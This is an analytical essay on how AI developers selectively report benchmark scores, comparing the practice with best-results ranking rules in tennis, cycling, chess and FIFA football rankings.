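Benchmarks that developers write themselves deserve more suspicion. Baack and colleagues counted 36 that a developer had fully or partly created and used on one of its own models. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a later example, BioMysteryBench, which Anthropic built and used to evaluate Claude Fable 5. A company may write a benchmark because no existing one covers an important skill, but it also knows more about the benchmark than its rivals and can decide whether to publish the benchmark after seeing how its own model performs.

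Outsiders usually can't tell why a score is missing. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, report no score on GPQA Diamond, although developers of similar models elsewhere do. The public record doesn't show whether they never ran the test or ran it and kept the result private.

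In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), Chan pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4o announcement included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o did worse than Claude 3 Opus on the other four, but had no scores to check.

Chan had better evidence about the choice of rival models. Anthropic's announcement compared Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4 scores from March 2023, although OpenAI had since released a better version, GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had scores. Chan thought Anthropic's choice was reasonable, because the old scores were the ones OpenAI had published when it released GPT-4. Chan also still judged Claude 3 slightly better from experience. Even so, an announcement can mislead readers about which model is ahead while using accurate scores on standard benchmarks.

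### Testing for an advantage on publicised benchmarks

If developers publicise the benchmarks that suit their models, those models should look less capable on the benchmarks nobody publicises. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and found no statistically significant difference. Google DeepMind funded the study and employs two of its five authors, and the other three work at Epoch AI.

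Ho and colleagues use a version of the difficulty-adjusted method that keeps predicted scores between 0% and 100%:

score = σ( slope × (ability − difficulty) )

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, which differs between benchmarks, controls how quickly scores rise with ability. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible scores. The ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year.

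For the test, they called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had ever published a score on it. They selected nine optimized-for benchmarks and ten others, all created since 2024 to make the two groups similar in difficulty. Then they estimated every model's ability separately from each group. To put both estimates on one scale, they included the same benchmark in both groups as an anchor, and repeated the analysis with different anchors.

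On average, models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the publicised benchmarks. Ho and colleagues equate this with a sixth of a year of progress, but at their own rate of 0.55 units a year it is slightly over a fifth, or about two and a half months. When they split the benchmarks at random instead, differences this large were fairly common. The p-values (the share of random splits with a difference at least as large) ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 depending on the anchor, and averaged 0.22.

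The test couldn't have reliably detected a moderate effect. If the differences from random splits were roughly normal, an average p-value of 0.22 implies that a difference had to be about 0.19 to 0.26 units to be significant at the 5% level, depending on whether the p-values are two-sided or one-sided. The true effect would have had to be about 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to nine months of progress, for the test to have an 80% chance of a significant result. The ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 units of one another, so an advantage too small to detect could still change their order if it was larger for some developers than for others.

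The definition of a publicised benchmark also weakens the test. If OpenAI alone had published results on a benchmark, it would count as publicised for Claude and Gemini too. That could dilute the effect of one developer's choices.

Many of the scores didn't come from developers. Ho and colleagues drew on Epoch AI's own evaluations and on outside leaderboards, which can include results that a developer left out of its announcement. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which compiles scores on 64 benchmarks, notes that developer-reported scores are concentrated in older benchmarks. The Rosetta Stone test excluded everything from before 2024. The test was therefore better suited to finding models tuned for popular benchmarks than to finding scores that developers had withheld.

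The method may also miss gains that all models share. If every model gained 5 points on publicised benchmarks because every developer trained for them, the fit would treat those benchmarks as 5 points easier and leave the models' estimated abilities unchanged. In the simple additive version with no missing scores, the anchor alone would determine the models' average ability, so the average difference between the two groups would be exactly zero however large the shared gain. The real analysis has missing scores and nonlinear responses, so some of a shared gain might show up, but it is hard to say how much.

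The result is therefore evidence against a very large advantage that differs between models. It doesn't show that developers report their results evenly.

The same study gives a reason to doubt the assumption behind difficulty adjustment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its estimated ability predicted, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Some Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. If Anthropic left out image tests or Google left out coding tests, the missing scores would tend to be lower than predicted.

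### Ranking models from a mostly empty table

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, studied what happens when scores come only from developers. They collected 5,371 published scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which fill 10.3% of the table of configurations and benchmarks. The average configuration has about 15 scores. If developers had picked them at random, two configurations would share only one or two benchmarks, so comparing models only on shared benchmarks would discard most of the evidence.

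Lin and Lin ranked the same models twice, first from a curated suite of ten benchmarks and then from all the benchmarks available, with an adjustment for difficulty. They checked both rankings against benchmarks they had held back. Including the extra scores raised the average rank correlation from 0.804 to 0.839 for models with at least three scores in the curated suite. But developers had also chosen to publish the held-back scores, so a ranking could predict those scores well and still share their bias.

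Lin and Lin studied the effect of missing scores by deleting some from a nearly complete set of results for 30 model configurations on 143 tasks from BIG-bench, an older collection of language tasks. In some trials they deleted scores at random. In others, the scores they kept tended to be high or low compared with other models' scores on the same task. The strongest setting that favoured high scores gave a result one standard deviation above the task's average about seven times the weight of an average result in the random draw of scores to keep.

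The table gives the correlation between the resulting ranking and the models' scores on tasks that played no part in it.

| Share of scores kept | At random | Favouring high scores | Favouring low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.174 | 0.112 | 0.074 |
| 50% | 0.212 | 0.133 | 0.134 |
| 75% | 0.206 | 0.148 | 0.188 |

A random half of the scores gave a better ranking than three-quarters of the scores selected with a preference for high ones. Which scores are missing can therefore matter more than how many, even after adjusting for difficulty. The experiment only approximates a developer hiding its model's weak spots, because favoring high scores also keeps more results from models that are strong in general. The correlations are also low throughout, since one overall ranking predicts results on single BIG-bench tasks poorly even from complete data.

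Missing scores can lower the correlation even when developers don't choose them favourably. When Lin and Lin copied the pattern of gaps from developers' real reports onto the BIG-bench table, regardless of the scores there, the correlation fell from 0.230 to 0.084. They can't tell how much real developers' choices depend on the scores, because the unpublished results are unknown.

A developer can also influence an average by reporting several similar benchmarks. If all benchmarks count equally, reporting results on three sets of competition mathematics problems and one coding test gives mathematics three-quarters of the weight. When Lin and Lin added four copies of one benchmark to their table, models moved an average of 1.9 places with equal weights. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced this to 0.6 places.

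That correction could increase the movement when models had scores on different copies. When only a quarter of the models with the original score also had the copies, the average movement was 0.76 places, compared with 0.68 under equal weights. Lin and Lin reduced it to 0.15 places by calculating the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks that had reported scores for that model.

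Some researchers restrict the list of benchmarks instead. To decide which benchmarks to check for faults, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) took the benchmark tables from five recent model releases and kept only the tests that appeared in at least two. The same rule would remove tests that only one developer chose to report from a comparison, but it wouldn't restore a test that all five had chosen to leave out.

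The most direct solution is for an outsider to run the tests. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), the benchmarking organisation Artificial Analysis tests every widely available model on a common set of benchmarks. Developers then can't choose the benchmarks, although the organisation's choice still affects the ranking. Some scores are still missing, since the September 2026 snapshot that Lin and Lin used, with 605 configurations and 14 benchmarks, had 64% of the possible scores.

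Incomplete coverage can also mislead researchers about the pace of progress. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) used Epoch AI's archive to compare how often developers' benchmark results advance. Meta's advances appeared further apart than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but the paper attributes this partly to coverage, because Meta had results on only 9 of the 20 main benchmarks.

### MLPerf's fixed list of workloads

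Companies that sell AI hardware can also choose their tests, but from a short public list. The industry consortium MLCommons runs a set of speed tests called MLPerf. MLCommons says the training tests measure how fast a system can train a model to a target level of quality. Each test uses a particular kind of model, called a workload, and a company can enter some and skip others.

Version 1.0 of the data-centre tests had six workloads. Dell Technologies' *Measuring System Performance* separates the workloads that Dell officially submitted from others, including 3D UNet, which analyses medical scans, and DLRM, which recommends products. Dell produced its results for those two after the submission. A missing result in the official table can therefore mean that a company wasn't ready in time rather than that its system was slow.

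MLPerf leaves companies less freedom within each workload. In a 2021 presentation, Kanter explained that entrants must run a test a set number of times and submit the logs from every run. They then review one another's entries. Before MLPerf publishes all the results, they may borrow settings from a rival and submit again. These rules limit the gain from a lucky run or better tuning, but they don't stop a chip maker from entering only the workloads that suit its chips.

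But the fixed list makes omissions easy to see. A buyer who knows there are six workloads can ask a supplier about the missing ones, whereas nobody can list all the benchmarks that an AI developer might have put in an announcement. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* also require a company that quotes a result to name the version and the benchmark, and to give the entry's identification number. A reader can use that number to look up the official entry and see which other workloads the company submitted. If MLCommons hasn't reviewed the result, the company must say so in a footnote.

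### A different model for each benchmark

A developer can report a score on every benchmark and still mislead readers if the scores come from different models. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the published results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

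*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) treats LeCun's remark as an admission of manipulation. The remark is important evidence because it comes from a senior insider, but LeCun was leaving the company and was highly critical of it, and he didn't give the number of models or the size of the gain. He was also referring to published benchmark results, not to the specially tuned version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on the Arena. Epoch AI's lower score for Llama 4 Maverick on GPQA Diamond can't confirm the remark, because the gap was within the margin of error.

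Suppose a developer has one variant that scores 80 on coding and 50 on conversation, and another that scores 60 and 75. Their averages are 65 and 67.5. The developer can publish the first variant's coding score and the second's conversation score, which average 77.5. Both scores are accurate, but no customer can get a model that achieves both.

A developer also gains more by choosing a model separately for each benchmark than by choosing one model for all of them. Suppose a developer has ten variants whose true scores on each of nine benchmarks have a standard deviation of 3 points, and a variant's score on one benchmark is unrelated to its scores on the others. Picking the variant with the best average raises the developer's average by about 1.5 points, while picking the best variant for each benchmark raises it by about 4.6. The difference would be smaller if the same variants tended to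 do well on everything.

A table built this way has no missing scores, so comparing models on shared benchmarks or adjusting for difficulty would not correct it. To do that, an outsider would have to run the released model on every benchmark in the table.

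## Sports rankings that count only the best results

Several sports rank competitors on a fixed number of their best results and drop the rest. These rankings give some evidence of how entrants behave when a bad result doesn't count against them. Sports results are also public, so outsiders can see even the dropped ones.

Suppose a competitor has entered n events. The organisers add up the best m results and ignore the others. Best-of-k is the special case in which m is 1. If w is the lowest result that currently counts, a new result x changes the total by

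gain = the larger of 0 and (x − w)

A competitor with fewer than m results drops nothing, so w is zero and all of x counts. If events can't give negative points, entering another one cannot lower the total, though it can take money, time and energy. Most of these rankings remove results after a set period, so the total can fall even if the competitor does nothing. In tennis that period is 52 weeks, so a player whose best results are about to expire needs new ones to keep the same total.

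Counting more results doesn't always help the steadier competitor. In an invented example, competitor A enters four events and scores 75 in each. Competitor B enters eight and scores 100, 80, 60, 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0.

| Results counted, m | A's total | B's total | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 100 | B |
| 2 | 150 | 180 | B |
| 3 | 225 | 240 | B |
| 4 | 300 | 280 | A |
| 5 | 300 | 310 | B |
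| 8 | 300 | 340 | B |

A averages 75 and B averages 42.5, but A leads only when m is 4. A smaller m helps B by dropping its bad results, and a larger m helps because B entered more events.

### Men's tennis and the best 14

The Association of Tennis Professionals (ATP) published its first computer ranking of male players in August 1973. The ranking was originally an average, according to *The Rankings That Changed Tennis* (Buddell, 2023). The ATP added up a player's points from the past 52 weeks and divided them by the number of tournaments he had played, or by 12 if he had played fewer. An early loss therefore lowered a player's average, and even winning a small tournament could lower a top player's average.

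In 1977 Guillermo Vilas won 16 titles, twice as many as Jimmy Connors, but finished the year ranked second to Connors. Petkovski (2023), in *Looking back at 50 years of rankings*, blames the averaging rule, which penalised Vilas for playing so much. The rule also allowed players to rise by not playing while their old losses expired.

In 1990, the first season of the ATP Tour, the ATP replaced the average with the total of a player's best 14 results over 52 weeks because it wanted players to compete more often. Sources disagree on whether the 14 had to include the four Grand Slams, tennis's biggest tournaments. Open Era Rankings' *Ranking Rules Between 1990 and 1992* lists them as compulsory for players who qualified directly. Petkovski writes that they didn't have to count, and notes that Stefan Edberg ended 1990 as No. 1 after first-round losses at two of them. They were probably optional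 by the end of the decade, because Roberts (1999), in *Tennis*, describes compulsory results as a change planned for 2000.

Larry Scott, the ATP Tour's chief operating officer, told Roberts that it was not uncommon for a player to enter 28 events, in which case half the results didn't count. Without a comparable figure for the 1980s, we can't tell how much the new rule increased play. The 1990 tour also gave players a new financial reason to enter, because it let smaller tournaments pay them to appear, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ATP Outlines New Tour Schedule*.

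The main criticism was that early losses did not lower a player's ranking. The British player Tim Henman said that after losing, "I can go and play in more tournaments and make it up." Ivan Lendl, a former No. 1, complained in 1992 that 15 "lousy results" could go uncounted if a player had 14 better ones. Scott said many people believed the rule had led to some lacklustre performances and had made players compete too much to make up for bad results. In 1999 Yevgeny Kafelnikov became No. 1 despite losing his opening match at six tournaments in a row. These are opinions and examples rather than measurements of effort, but Scott was describing a flaw in his own organisation's ranking.

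Some players also gained from the rule by specialising. Thomas Muster won 12 titles in 1995, 11 of them on clay, and reached No. 1 early the next year. Pete Sampras accepted that Muster was the best player on clay but not that he was the best overall. Muster's clay results reflected skill, and more matches on clay would presumably have confirmed them. Under the ranking rule, he could collect most of his points on his best surface and drop weaker results on other surfaces, much as a developer can publish the benchmarks that suit its model.

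### The women's tour under three rules

The women's tour used three ranking rules within four years, and the best data on schedules come from the first change. In 1996 the tour ranked players by their average points, with a minimum divisor of 14. In 1997 it added up the points from every tournament a player had entered in the past 12 months, according to Infoplease's *Final 1997 Computer Rankings*. Under that rule, entering another event couldn't lower a player's total. By 1999 the tour counted only a player's best 18 results.

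Burns (1997), in *WTA Means More Play*, counted how many tournaments each player entered in roughly the first 19 weeks of 1996 and 1997. Nobody entered more than nine in 1996, but 13 players entered at least ten in 1997. Prize money had barely changed, and the number of places in the draws had risen by only 6%, from 816 to 868.

The increase came mostly from players below the top five. According to Burns's list, the five highest-ranked players in May 1997 entered 25 tournaments between them, compared with 24 a year earlier. The next 20 entered 168, up 37% from 123. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the rule rewarded playing, so players who entered more events were more likely to be in the top 25. Since there were few new places, many of the added entries must have displaced other players.

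Amanda Coetzer rose from 17th to 4th in the 1997 tennis ranking with one title and 26 losses, ahead of Monica Seles, who finished fifth with three titles and 13 losses. Kamakshi Tandon called the 1997 ranking rule "a pure quantity system" in *The Rally*, an exchange between two tennis writers (Tignor, 2011).

Counting only the best 18 results reduced the reward for playing more events, but players still entered more than could count. *WTA Tour Statistical Abstract* (Waltz, 1999) gives the schedules of that year's top 25. Eighteen of them played more than 18 tournaments, and the median was 23. Elena Likhovtseva played 29, so 11 of her results didn't count. Serena Williams ranked fourth after playing only 11. Players had other reasons to keep playing, including prize money, but an extra loss didn't reduce anyone's total.

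### Compulsory results since 2000

In 2000 the ATP kept a best-results rule but gave players much less choice over which results counted. It increased the number of counted results from 14 to 18, and 13 of them had to come from the four Grand Slams and nine other major tournaments. A player who missed one of these received zero for it. The other five were the player's best results elsewhere.

The rule from 2026 is similar. Open Era Rankings' *Ranking Rules Starting with 2026* describes a total of 18 results from the four Grand Slams, eight Masters tournaments (the next tier), and the player's six best other tournaments. But only players who get into the big events have to count them, so lower-ranked players can still choose from almost everything they play. Players can also replace up to three Masters results with results from smaller tournaments held later.

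### Chasing points in cycling

Road cycling's governing body, the Union Cycliste Internationale (UCI), ranked each men's team by the combined points of its ten highest-scoring riders. It used results from 2020 to 2022 to decide which 18 teams would hold places in the top division, the WorldTour, for the next three seasons.

Riders earned no points for a poor race but didn't lose any, so teams had to decide where their riders could earn the most. The points often didn't match the difficulty of the race. Winning a stage of the Tour de France earned 120 points, while winning a third-tier one-day race such as Heistse Pijl earned 125, according to Cyclingnews' *UCI overhauls ranking points system, gives Israel-Premier Tech a reprieve*.

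Teams in danger of relegation changed which races they entered. In Cycling Weekly's *WorldTour relegation battle angers and confuses teams*, Matt White, head sports director of BikeExchange-Jayco, said in April 2022 that his team was entering more one-day races than ever. That summer, Dan McLay, a sprinter on another team, said that big teams were sending star riders to small one-day races for the points, which gave those races stronger fields.

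The points also changed tactics within major races. At the 2022 Vuelta a España, a three-week Grand Tour, the EF Education-EasyPost team tried to get three riders into the top 12 instead of backing one for the top three. Cycling Weekly's *How the WorldTour relegation battle is negatively impacting racing* reports that finishing sixth, tenth and eleventh would earn 580 points, compared with 575 for finishing third. A rider on the team said everybody should be racing for first place.

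These accounts come from interviews, not a count of who raced where. But people from several teams described the same response, and the points table gave teams a reason for it. Not every threatened team responded this way at first. Lotto Soudal planned to send its star sprinter, Caleb Ewan, to the Tour of Turkey, where winning six stages would have earned five points fewer than winning the one-day Paris-Camembert. Lotto Soudal and Israel-Premier Tech lost their WorldTour places at the end of the season.

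For 2023, the UCI gave more points to the Grand Tours, individual stages and the five most prestigious one-day races. It also counted 20 riders per team instead of ten. In its announcement, the UCI said it wanted teams to enter their best riders in the most important races. It expected that counting more riders would reduce the effect of an injury and ease pressures that could lead riders to race too many days and tempt them to dope.

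The 2023 Giro d'Italia, another Grand Tour, gave the first evidence of how the new scale worked. Cyclingnews' *Five ways the UCI points system will change* reported that a stage win now earned 210 points and that the top 15 finishers on each stage scored, up from the top five. Derek Gee of Israel-Premier Tech finished in the top ten on six stages and earned almost 700 more points than he would have under the old scale. His team rose to 15th in the three-year ranking. EF had no rider high in the overall standings but earned 1,020 points, 660 more than before, largely by attacking on individual stages.

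The Giro therefore offered better rewards for the kind of racing the UCI wanted. The race doesn't show how much teams had cut back on minor races, and because it took place in the first season of a three-year cycle, it is weak evidence of what teams do when relegation is close. Counting points from 20 riders also gives a team a reason to seek points for more of its squad. The richest teams still did best, with Ineos Grenadiers earning 2,781 points.

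### Strength of field in chess

The International Chess Federation (FIDE) runs a season-long ranking called the FIDE Circuit. It offers a route into the Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world championship. The 2025 regulations, published by FIDE (2024), add up a player's seven highest event scores. Players enter different tournaments, so FIDE multiplies the points for their finishing places by the strength of the field:

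event score = points for place × (average rating − 2500) / 100

The average covers the eight highest-rated players, or six in some small elite events. An outright winner gets 11 points before scaling, which becomes 27.5 if the average rating is 2750 and stays at 11 if it is 2600. Without the scaling, a strong player could fill all seven places with wins against weak opposition. With it, a player would need to win five events averaging 2600 to match two wins at 2750, and would use up five of the seven places.

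FIDE also limits other easy ways to score. The regulations exclude standard tournaments with an average rating below 2550 and reduce the score for events with several games a day on two or more days. At most five of the seven results can come from tournaments with fewer than 50 players. Other rules limit tournaments dominated by players from one country. Colodro (2024) explains in *FIDE Circuit* that FIDE excluded single-country events, apart from national championships, to stop federations from arranging last-minute tournaments to help their own players. A federation that does this is like an AI developer that writes its own benchmark, except that FIDE decides which tournaments count.

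The scaling can still give odd results. In early 2024, four players tied for first in the top section of the Tata Steel tournament. FIDE awarded points for only three places, so the four shared them, and the three who lost the tie-breaks each scored less than the winner of the weaker second section. FIDE awarded points for more places the next year.

Measuring an event's strength by its top eight players also favoured events with a few strong entrants and a weaker field. For 2026–27, FIDE uses the top 12. McGourty calculates in *FIDE Circuit Becomes 2-Year Qualification Cycle* that this change lowers the winner's score from 12.43 to 7.46 in Tata Steel's second section, but only from 27.84 to 25.78 in the top section.

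Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu won the 2025 Circuit with 115.17 points, of which only 8.44 came from tournaments with at least 50 players. One of his seven scores was a zero from the World Cup, which he needed to meet the requirement for two large events. He also had to drop two scores from small events because he already had five others. The requirement made him play against larger fields, but he still earned over 90% of his points in small tournaments, which many players can enter only by invitation. FIDE responded to criticism of this by adding a separate ranking for large tournaments. The main ranking now counts the best 12 results over two years, and FIDE (2025) requires at least eight results to qualify for the Candidates.

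### What limits selective entry, and what it costs

To see how much compulsory events can help, suppose a player enters 28 tournaments of equal value, with results normally distributed around the player's average. The last column shows how far the average of the counted results is expected to exceed the average of all 28. The numbers are only illustrative because real tennis points are less evenly spread.

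| Rule | Results dropped | Excess, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Best 14 | 14 | 0.8 |
| Best 18 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 13 compulsory, best 5 of the other 15 | 10 | 0.3 |

The second and third rules drop the same number of results, but the third gives a lower excess because the player can't choose which of the 13 compulsory results to drop.

Compulsory events can also penalise players for being injured. Greg Rusedski objected in 1999 that the new rule would have given him three zeros for an ankle injury at Wimbledon the year before. The ATP now lets players who have been out for at least 13 weeks replace some of these zeros. They can replace two if they missed three or more compulsory events, but none if they missed only one. A more generous exception would help injured players but would also make it easier to skip an event for convenience.

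Counting more results makes each lucky one less important, but it requires more entries. Individual players need the money and fitness to enter more tournaments, and cycling teams need more good riders. Once the number of counted results, m, exceeds the number of events that some competitors can enter, the ranking starts to reward quantity, as the women's ranking did in 1997.

Awarding more points for harder events lets competitors choose their events while reducing what they gain from easy ones. But it requires a good measure of difficulty, and competitors can exploit errors in that measure. *Testing the 'Bottleneck' Hypothesis in Professional Tennis Rankings* (Richey and Rodenberg, 2025) gives an example. After the ATP cut the points for Challenger tournaments, which are just below the main tour, reaching the semi-finals of one kind of Challenger earned 25 points, the same as winning a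 tournament in a lower tier. By the paper's calculation, a player who won 19 of those lower-tier tournaments would have finished 2024 ranked 125th. The calculation shows an incentive to enter easier tournaments, but doesn't measure how many players acted on it.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A tennis ranking may leave out a loss, but anyone can still look up the match. Waltz used the public results from 1999 to recalculate the women's ranking under the 1996 and 1997 rules and under the men's rule for 2000. Outsiders can't recalculate an AI leaderboard this way when a developer publishes one score and withholds the others.

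Athletes can also make only so many attempts, because they can't play two tournaments at once and need time to travel and recover. Entering 28 events in a year was a heavy schedule for a tennis player, but a developer with enough computing power can test 28 model variants at the same time. The developer can also release only the variant that scored best, whereas a tennis player's good and bad results all come from the same person.

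The AI case is also more extreme because a developer may need only one good score. In the example with 28 results, the best 14 average 0.8 standard deviations above the player's mean, but the single best is 2.0 above it. Benchmark scores can also stay on a leaderboard indefinitely, while tennis results stop counting after a year.

Finally, the ATP wanted players to enter more tournaments, because tournaments need well-known players to attract spectators, so the extra entries under the best-14 rule were partly a benefit. An AI leaderboard that exists to measure ability has less reason to encourage extra entries, unless the additional scores are published and help readers judge the models.

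## Sports rankings that average or rate every result

When a ranking counts every result, competitors can't drop their bad ones, but they can skip events where they are likely to do badly. Men's tennis players could do this until 1990, because their ranking was an average. National football teams could do it until 2018. The evidence is better for football because qualifiers and championships have fixed schedules, while each national federation arranges its own friendlies (exhibition matches) and can decline to play them.

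Federations care about their rank because FIFA, football's world governing body, uses it in the World Cup draw. For the 2014 finals, the seven highest-ranked teams and the host, Brazil, went into eight different groups, so every other team had to share a group with one of them. FIFA used only the October 2013 ranking, so a federation could plan for that date.

### The football average before 2018

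Cea, Durán and colleagues (2019), in *An analytics approach to the FIFA ranking procedure and the World Cup*, set out the formula that FIFA introduced in 2006. Each match earned a team

points = result × importance × opponent strength × confederation strength

A win counted 3, a draw 1 and a loss 0. Match importance was 1 for a friendly, 2.5 for a qualifier, 3 for a continental championship and 4 for the World Cup finals. Opponent strength was 200 minus the opponent's rank, with 200 for the top team and a minimum of 50. The last factor was the average of the two teams' confederation weights, which before the 2014 World Cup ranged from 0.85 for Oceania to 1 for Europe and South America.

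FIFA then averaged a team's match points for each of the past four years and added the four averages, weighting the latest year at 1 and the earlier years at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Suppose a European team has played ten matches in the past year and averaged 700 points. It then beats the 20th-ranked team, also European, in a friendly. The win earns 3 × 1 × 180 × 1 = 540 points, which lowers the team's average to 685 (7,540 points from 11 matches). The table shows the new average after other possible friendlies, again with a confederation factor of 1.

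| Result of the friendly | Points earned | New average |
|---|---|---|
| Win over the top-ranked team | 600 | 691 |
| Win over the 20th-ranked team | 540 | 685 |
| Win over the 100th-ranked team | 300 | 664 |
| Draw with the 20th-ranked team | 180 | 653 |
| Loss to any team | 0 | 636 |

No friendly could earn more than 600 points, so playing one lowered the average of any team that had averaged more than that over the year. Cea and colleagues note that Chile, which averaged 674 points in the year to August 2014, would have lowered its rating by beating the best team in the world in a friendly. A fall of 15 points could easily move a team down a place. In October 2017, for example, fewer than ten points separated the teams in fifth and sixth.

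The formula gave a friendly less than half the points of a qualifier but still counted it as a full match when averaging. FIFA could have avoided most of the problem by dividing by the total importance of the matches instead of their number. If the ten matches in the example were qualifiers, their total importance would be 25, and the team would have 280 points per unit of importance. The friendly win over the 20th-ranked team would raise that to 290.

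### Teams that avoided friendlies

Bootsma (2015), in *Leverage position on the FIFA Ranking*, recalculated the ranking without friendlies for the four years to July 2014. 64% of teams would have had more points, but only 55% would have ranked higher. The share that would have ranked higher is smaller partly because the calculation removes every team's friendlies at once, and one team can rise only if another falls. The 64% figure is more relevant to a federation deciding its own schedule.

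Some weaker teams gained from friendlies. Belarus, for example, ranked 43 places higher than it would have on its competitive matches alone. The incentive to avoid friendlies was strongest for teams competing for a top seeding.

Switzerland took the last of the seven seeded places for the 2014 finals with 1,138 points, two more than the Netherlands and Italy. Switzerland had played three friendlies in the preceding year and Italy had played six. Italy had the better average in competitive matches, 838 points to 806, but averaged only 105 in its friendlies, two of which it lost. By Bootsma's figures, leaving out one of those defeats would have raised Italy's rating by about 35 points and put it ahead of Switzerland.

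The averages in Bootsma's paper don't support its claim that England would also have overtaken Switzerland by playing one friendly fewer. England was 58 points behind, and leaving out its only defeat would have added about 44. Cea and colleagues calculated a much larger effect for Chile, which was 12th when FIFA chose the seeds and would have been second if it had played no friendlies that year.

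These calculations don't show why a federation chose its schedule. The clearest evidence of intent is from Romania and Wales before the July 2015 draw for the World Cup qualifiers. Romania's federation took advice from a consultant on how the ranking worked, according to The Day's *Romania, Wales set to be surprise World Cup top seeds*. Its president, Razvan Burleanu, said he had been interested in how FIFA calculated it. Romania played one friendly in the year before the draw and Wales played none. Both were among the top seeds, ahead of Italy and France.

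Avoiding friendlies was not enough by itself. Romania was also unbeaten in its qualifiers for the 2016 European Championship, and Wales was leading its group. The Set Pieces' *Beating the system* describes Wales's 17 months without a friendly as deliberate, but notes that federations that skip friendlies lose income and a low-risk way to try out new players.

Poland did the same before the draw for the 2018 finals. According to theScore's *FIFA rankings review could lose 'loophole' used by top seed Poland*, it played one friendly between the 2016 European Championship and November 2017 and averaged 790 points a match, while Spain averaged 651. Poland was sixth in the ranking FIFA used for the draw, and Spain was eighth and missed the top pot.

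Ley, Van de Wiele and Van Eetvelde (2017), in *Ranking soccer teams on basis of their current strength*, estimated each team's strength from the goals in its matches, allowing for its opponents. Their table puts Spain second and Poland 14th, though their text puts Poland 15th. They also point out that Poland finished last in its group at the finals, but three matches are weak evidence of a team's strength. The draw is a stronger point because it put Spain and Portugal in one group and Belgium and England in another, so Poland's choice of schedule affected other teams.

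A federation could also choose its opponents. *How to improve a team's position in the FIFA ranking?* (Lasek, Szlavik and colleagues, 2016) used statistical models to find future matches that would improve a team's position. Abernethy (2018), in *Dynamic Network 3*, reports that one of the paper's examples is Ukraine, which could have had a better seeding for the 2016 European Championship by following this method. The result is from a simulation, so it shows that a federation could exploit the formula but not how many did.

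### Minimum divisors in football and golf

FIFA's formula partly protected against inactivity by dividing a team's points by five if it played fewer than five matches in a year. A team with four matches averaging 700 points therefore had a yearly score of 560. A friendly win worth 540 points would raise this to 668, and a defeat would leave it unchanged. But from the sixth match on, any result below the team's average lowered its score.

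Teams played an average of 4.2 competitive matches a year in the period Bootsma studied, so many needed a friendly to reach the minimum of five. The minimum did not encourage friendlies in a busy qualifying season, when the draws were approaching and the ranking mattered most.

Golf uses a much higher minimum. The Official World Golf Ranking adds up a player's points over two years, with recent events counting more, and divides by the number of events played or by 40, whichever is larger. In a simplified example, a golfer with 60 points from 30 events gets 60/40 = 1.5, not 2. If the golfer enters another event and earns no points, the score stays at 1.5. A golfer with 90 points from 45 events has an average of 2, and another event without points lowers it to 1.96.

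Golfers therefore have reason to play about 20 events a year and be more selective about any beyond that. The divisor's effect on their schedules is less clear, because prize money also encourages them to play, and a golfer who enters 20 events might have done so under a plain average.

A higher minimum would also have stopped friendlies from lowering football teams' averages. With a minimum of 15 matches, the team in the first example would have had 7,000/15 = 467 points, and its win over the 20th-ranked team would have raised this to 503. But if hardly any team plays as many matches as the minimum, the divisor is the same for nearly every team and the average works like a total, which rewards playing more, as the women's tennis ranking did in 1997.

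A higher minimum wouldn't have solved the problem for World Cup hosts. A host doesn't have to qualify, so it plays mostly friendlies for two years. Brazil, the 2014 host, played 36 friendlies and only 16 competitive matches in four years. It was seventh in the July 2014 ranking but would have been fourth on competitive matches alone.

### Football's rating since 2018

FIFA replaced the average in 2018 with a version of the Elo system used in chess. FIFA listed among the benefits that teams would no longer be able to influence their rank by avoiding friendlies. After each match, a team's rating changes as follows:

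new rating = old rating + I × (W − E)

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/600))

W is the actual result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss), E is the expected result, and d is the team's rating minus its opponent's. I is the importance of the match, which ranges from 5 for a friendly outside the official international dates to 60 for the last rounds of the World Cup. A friendly on the official dates has an importance of 10, and a World Cup qualifier has 25.

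In FIFA's example, a team rated 1300 beats a team rated 1500 in a qualifier. The winner's expected result was 0.32, so it gains 25 × (1 − 0.32) = 17 points, and its opponent loses 17.

An ordinary win can't lower a team's rating, because E is always below 1. But FIFA counts a win in a penalty shoot-out as only 0.75, so a team rated more than 286 points above its opponent can win a shoot-out and still lose points, unless the match is in the knock-out rounds of a major tournament. Low importance also no longer counts against friendlies, since it reduces the possible gain and the possible loss by the same proportion.

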